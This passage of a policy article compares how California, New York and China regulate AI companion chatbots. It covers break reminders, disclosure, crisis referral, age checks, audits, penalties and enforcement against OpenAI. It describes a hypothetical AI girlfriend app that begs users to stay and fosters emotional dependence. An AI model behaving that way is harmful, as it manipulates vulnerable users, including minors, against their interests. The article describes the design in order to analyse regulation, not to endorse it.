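| Exit | None | None, but the chatbot should not discourage breaks | None | Must stop on request by window, voice or keyword |
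| Breaks | Reminder every 3 hours for known minors, until the end of 2026 | Usage reminders, 1 hour a session and 2 hours a day by default | None | Reminder every 2 hours |
| AI disclosure | If a reasonable person would be misled | Repeated during long chats, in suitable language | At the start and every 3 hours | Always, and again if the user seems dependent |
| Reporting channel | None | To the operator, and to the attorney general by 2028 | None | Complaints portal with deadlines and outcomes |
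| Crisis protocol | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, plus a parental alert or direct helpline access if danger is imminent | Detection and referral | Intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
| Published figures | Yearly count of referrals, from July 2027 | None, only a summary of the audit | None | None, though regulators receive safety assessments |
| Outside audit | None | First by 2029, then every 2 years | None | None of overall safety |
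| Penalties | None set | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to 200,000 yuan, or an order to stop the service |
| Private suits | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation | Yes, for actual harm | No | None created by the rules |

Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* is the source for New York's penalty figures and adds that the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. China's largest fine is only about $30,000, so the power to stop a service is the greater threat to operators. California exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from the audits until 2032, which presumably includes the makers of small companion apps such as Nomi.

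### One companion app under each law

Suppose a companion app offers a virtual girlfriend that remembers everything, sends messages at midnight, and begs users to stay when they say goodbye. The app has no reporting form, and its users include a 30-year-old and a 15-year-old.

The company could comply with SB 243 and New York's law while leaving its AI girlfriend almost unchanged. It would add a pop-up every three hours, a helpline message, and a line saying that she is an AI. Only the helpline message needs much engineering, because the app has to recognise when someone is suicidal. Few people would see the pop-up, since sessions that long are rare, and someone who chats for two hours every morning and evening might never see it.

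Adam's Law would require the company to give the 15-year-old a different product. The company would have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, flattering the user excessively or discouraging breaks. It would also have to turn off the chatbot's memory and midnight messages, and end the session after an hour. The company could leave the chatbot's begging unchanged for the 30-year-old once it had established his age.

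In China, the company could not offer a virtual girlfriend to the 15-year-old. It could still offer one to the adult, but the chatbot could not beg him to stay after he asked to leave. The rules also forbid operators from inducing emotional dependence by pandering to users of any age, although regulators will find that harder to judge than whether an exit button works.

*Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) supports the objection that the notices tell users what they already know. In more than a year of research, the institute Data & Society found that people who used chatbots for emotional support generally knew they were not talking to a human and took comfort in the conversations anyway. Oduro would restrict designs that encourage dependence in adults as well as children, and require disclosures to cover the chatbot's limitations and the signs of dependence. The Chinese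 exit rule and the Californian time limits work even if the user ignores every notice.

### Duties that lead to more monitoring

An operator has to analyse what people write in order to refer a suicidal user to a helpline. SB 243 lets the operator discard the risk score afterwards, because the yearly report needs only a total and may not include personal information. China's rules require more information about each user, because the operator has to know whose guardian to contact and may have to track each user's habits over time to notice dependence.

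Adam's Law also requires operators to keep some records for at least three years. The rule applies if an operator has alerted a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, and it covers records that indicate self-harm or the risk of it. The operator may not delete the child's account while it holds these records. They could help a bereaved family find out what happened, as the Raines tried to do. But a 16-year-old who survives a crisis and wants the records deleted will have to wait until adulthood. The rule also seems to give companies a reason to prefer the helpline button, because offering it does not by itself trigger the three-year requirement.

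Age checks affect adults too. Regulations proposed by California's attorney general would not let companies rely on a user's own statement of their age when the phone or app store can't supply it. The permitted methods include facial analysis, government identification, and cryptographic checks, which are the best for privacy because they reveal only whether someone is a minor. A company that chooses not to check ages has to apply the children's time limits to everyone, and can lift them only for users it actually knows are adults. Experts told Koh that people can get around age checks with a shared device or a virtual private network, which hides their location.

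The industry's published objections are mostly about cost. In the letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition led by CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, called an earlier version of the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless amended. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the coalition complained that the duties were too prescriptive and burdensome. The trade group TechNet worried about overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network worried about the cost to startups. The audit exemption for smaller companies and the later deletion of SB 243's rules for minors partly address these complaints.

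Civil-liberties groups focused on a different bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto a social media bill, which he signed the same day, because it could cut young people off from "essential information and experiences." Allowing two hours a day with a chatbot is much less restrictive than a ban, but the objection has some merit for a teenager who has no other private place to ask about abuse or sexuality. However, Adam's Law states that its limits on what a chatbot may say do not prevent it from giving children suitable information about abuse.

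### What the published figures leave out

California's first yearly reports, due from July 2027, will cover 2026. The only number they must contain is how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service. That total doesn't show how many referrals went to people in real danger, or how many people in danger got no referral. Two companies could report the same total even if most of one's referrals went to people in danger and most of the other's did not. A company could also double its total by lowering the threshold at which the helpline appears.

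Oduro proposes that companies report false positives and false negatives, along with how often they detect a crisis and how long it takes to hand the user over to human support. False positives are fairly easy to count if staff already review some of the flagged chats, but false negatives are harder. If 0.15% of users are in crisis and the detector catches 90% of them, only about 15 in 100,000 unflagged users are missed cases. Reviewers would have to read the chats of almost 670,000 unflagged users to find 100 missed cases. A better rule might require companies to test their detectors on a shared set of artificial conversations and a small sample of real ones from users who consent.

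Researchers have also called for operators to be required to give users a way to complain. Zhang Renwen of Nanyang Technological University told Koh that reporting tools like those on social media would help companies monitor risks and respond quickly. Oduro would add time limits for replies and human review of the most serious complaints, which China's rules leave to the company. Because users are less likely to report harms they enjoy, such as flattery, regulators would need both the complaint figures and the error rates. Australia's eSafety has already obtained figures on confirmed reports by demanding them.

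### Enforcement so far

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

The states have moved faster. In June 2026, several of them sent OpenAI a joint subpoena, a legal demand for information, about the safety of its users. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that the company promised to respond "constructively" and pointed to its age prediction and parental tools. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details but had received no answer by publication, so it is unclear which laws the states think OpenAI may have broken.

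Earlier that month, Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI over two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police. Florida was not among the 11 states with a chatbot law, so the lawsuit presumably relies on older, more general law.
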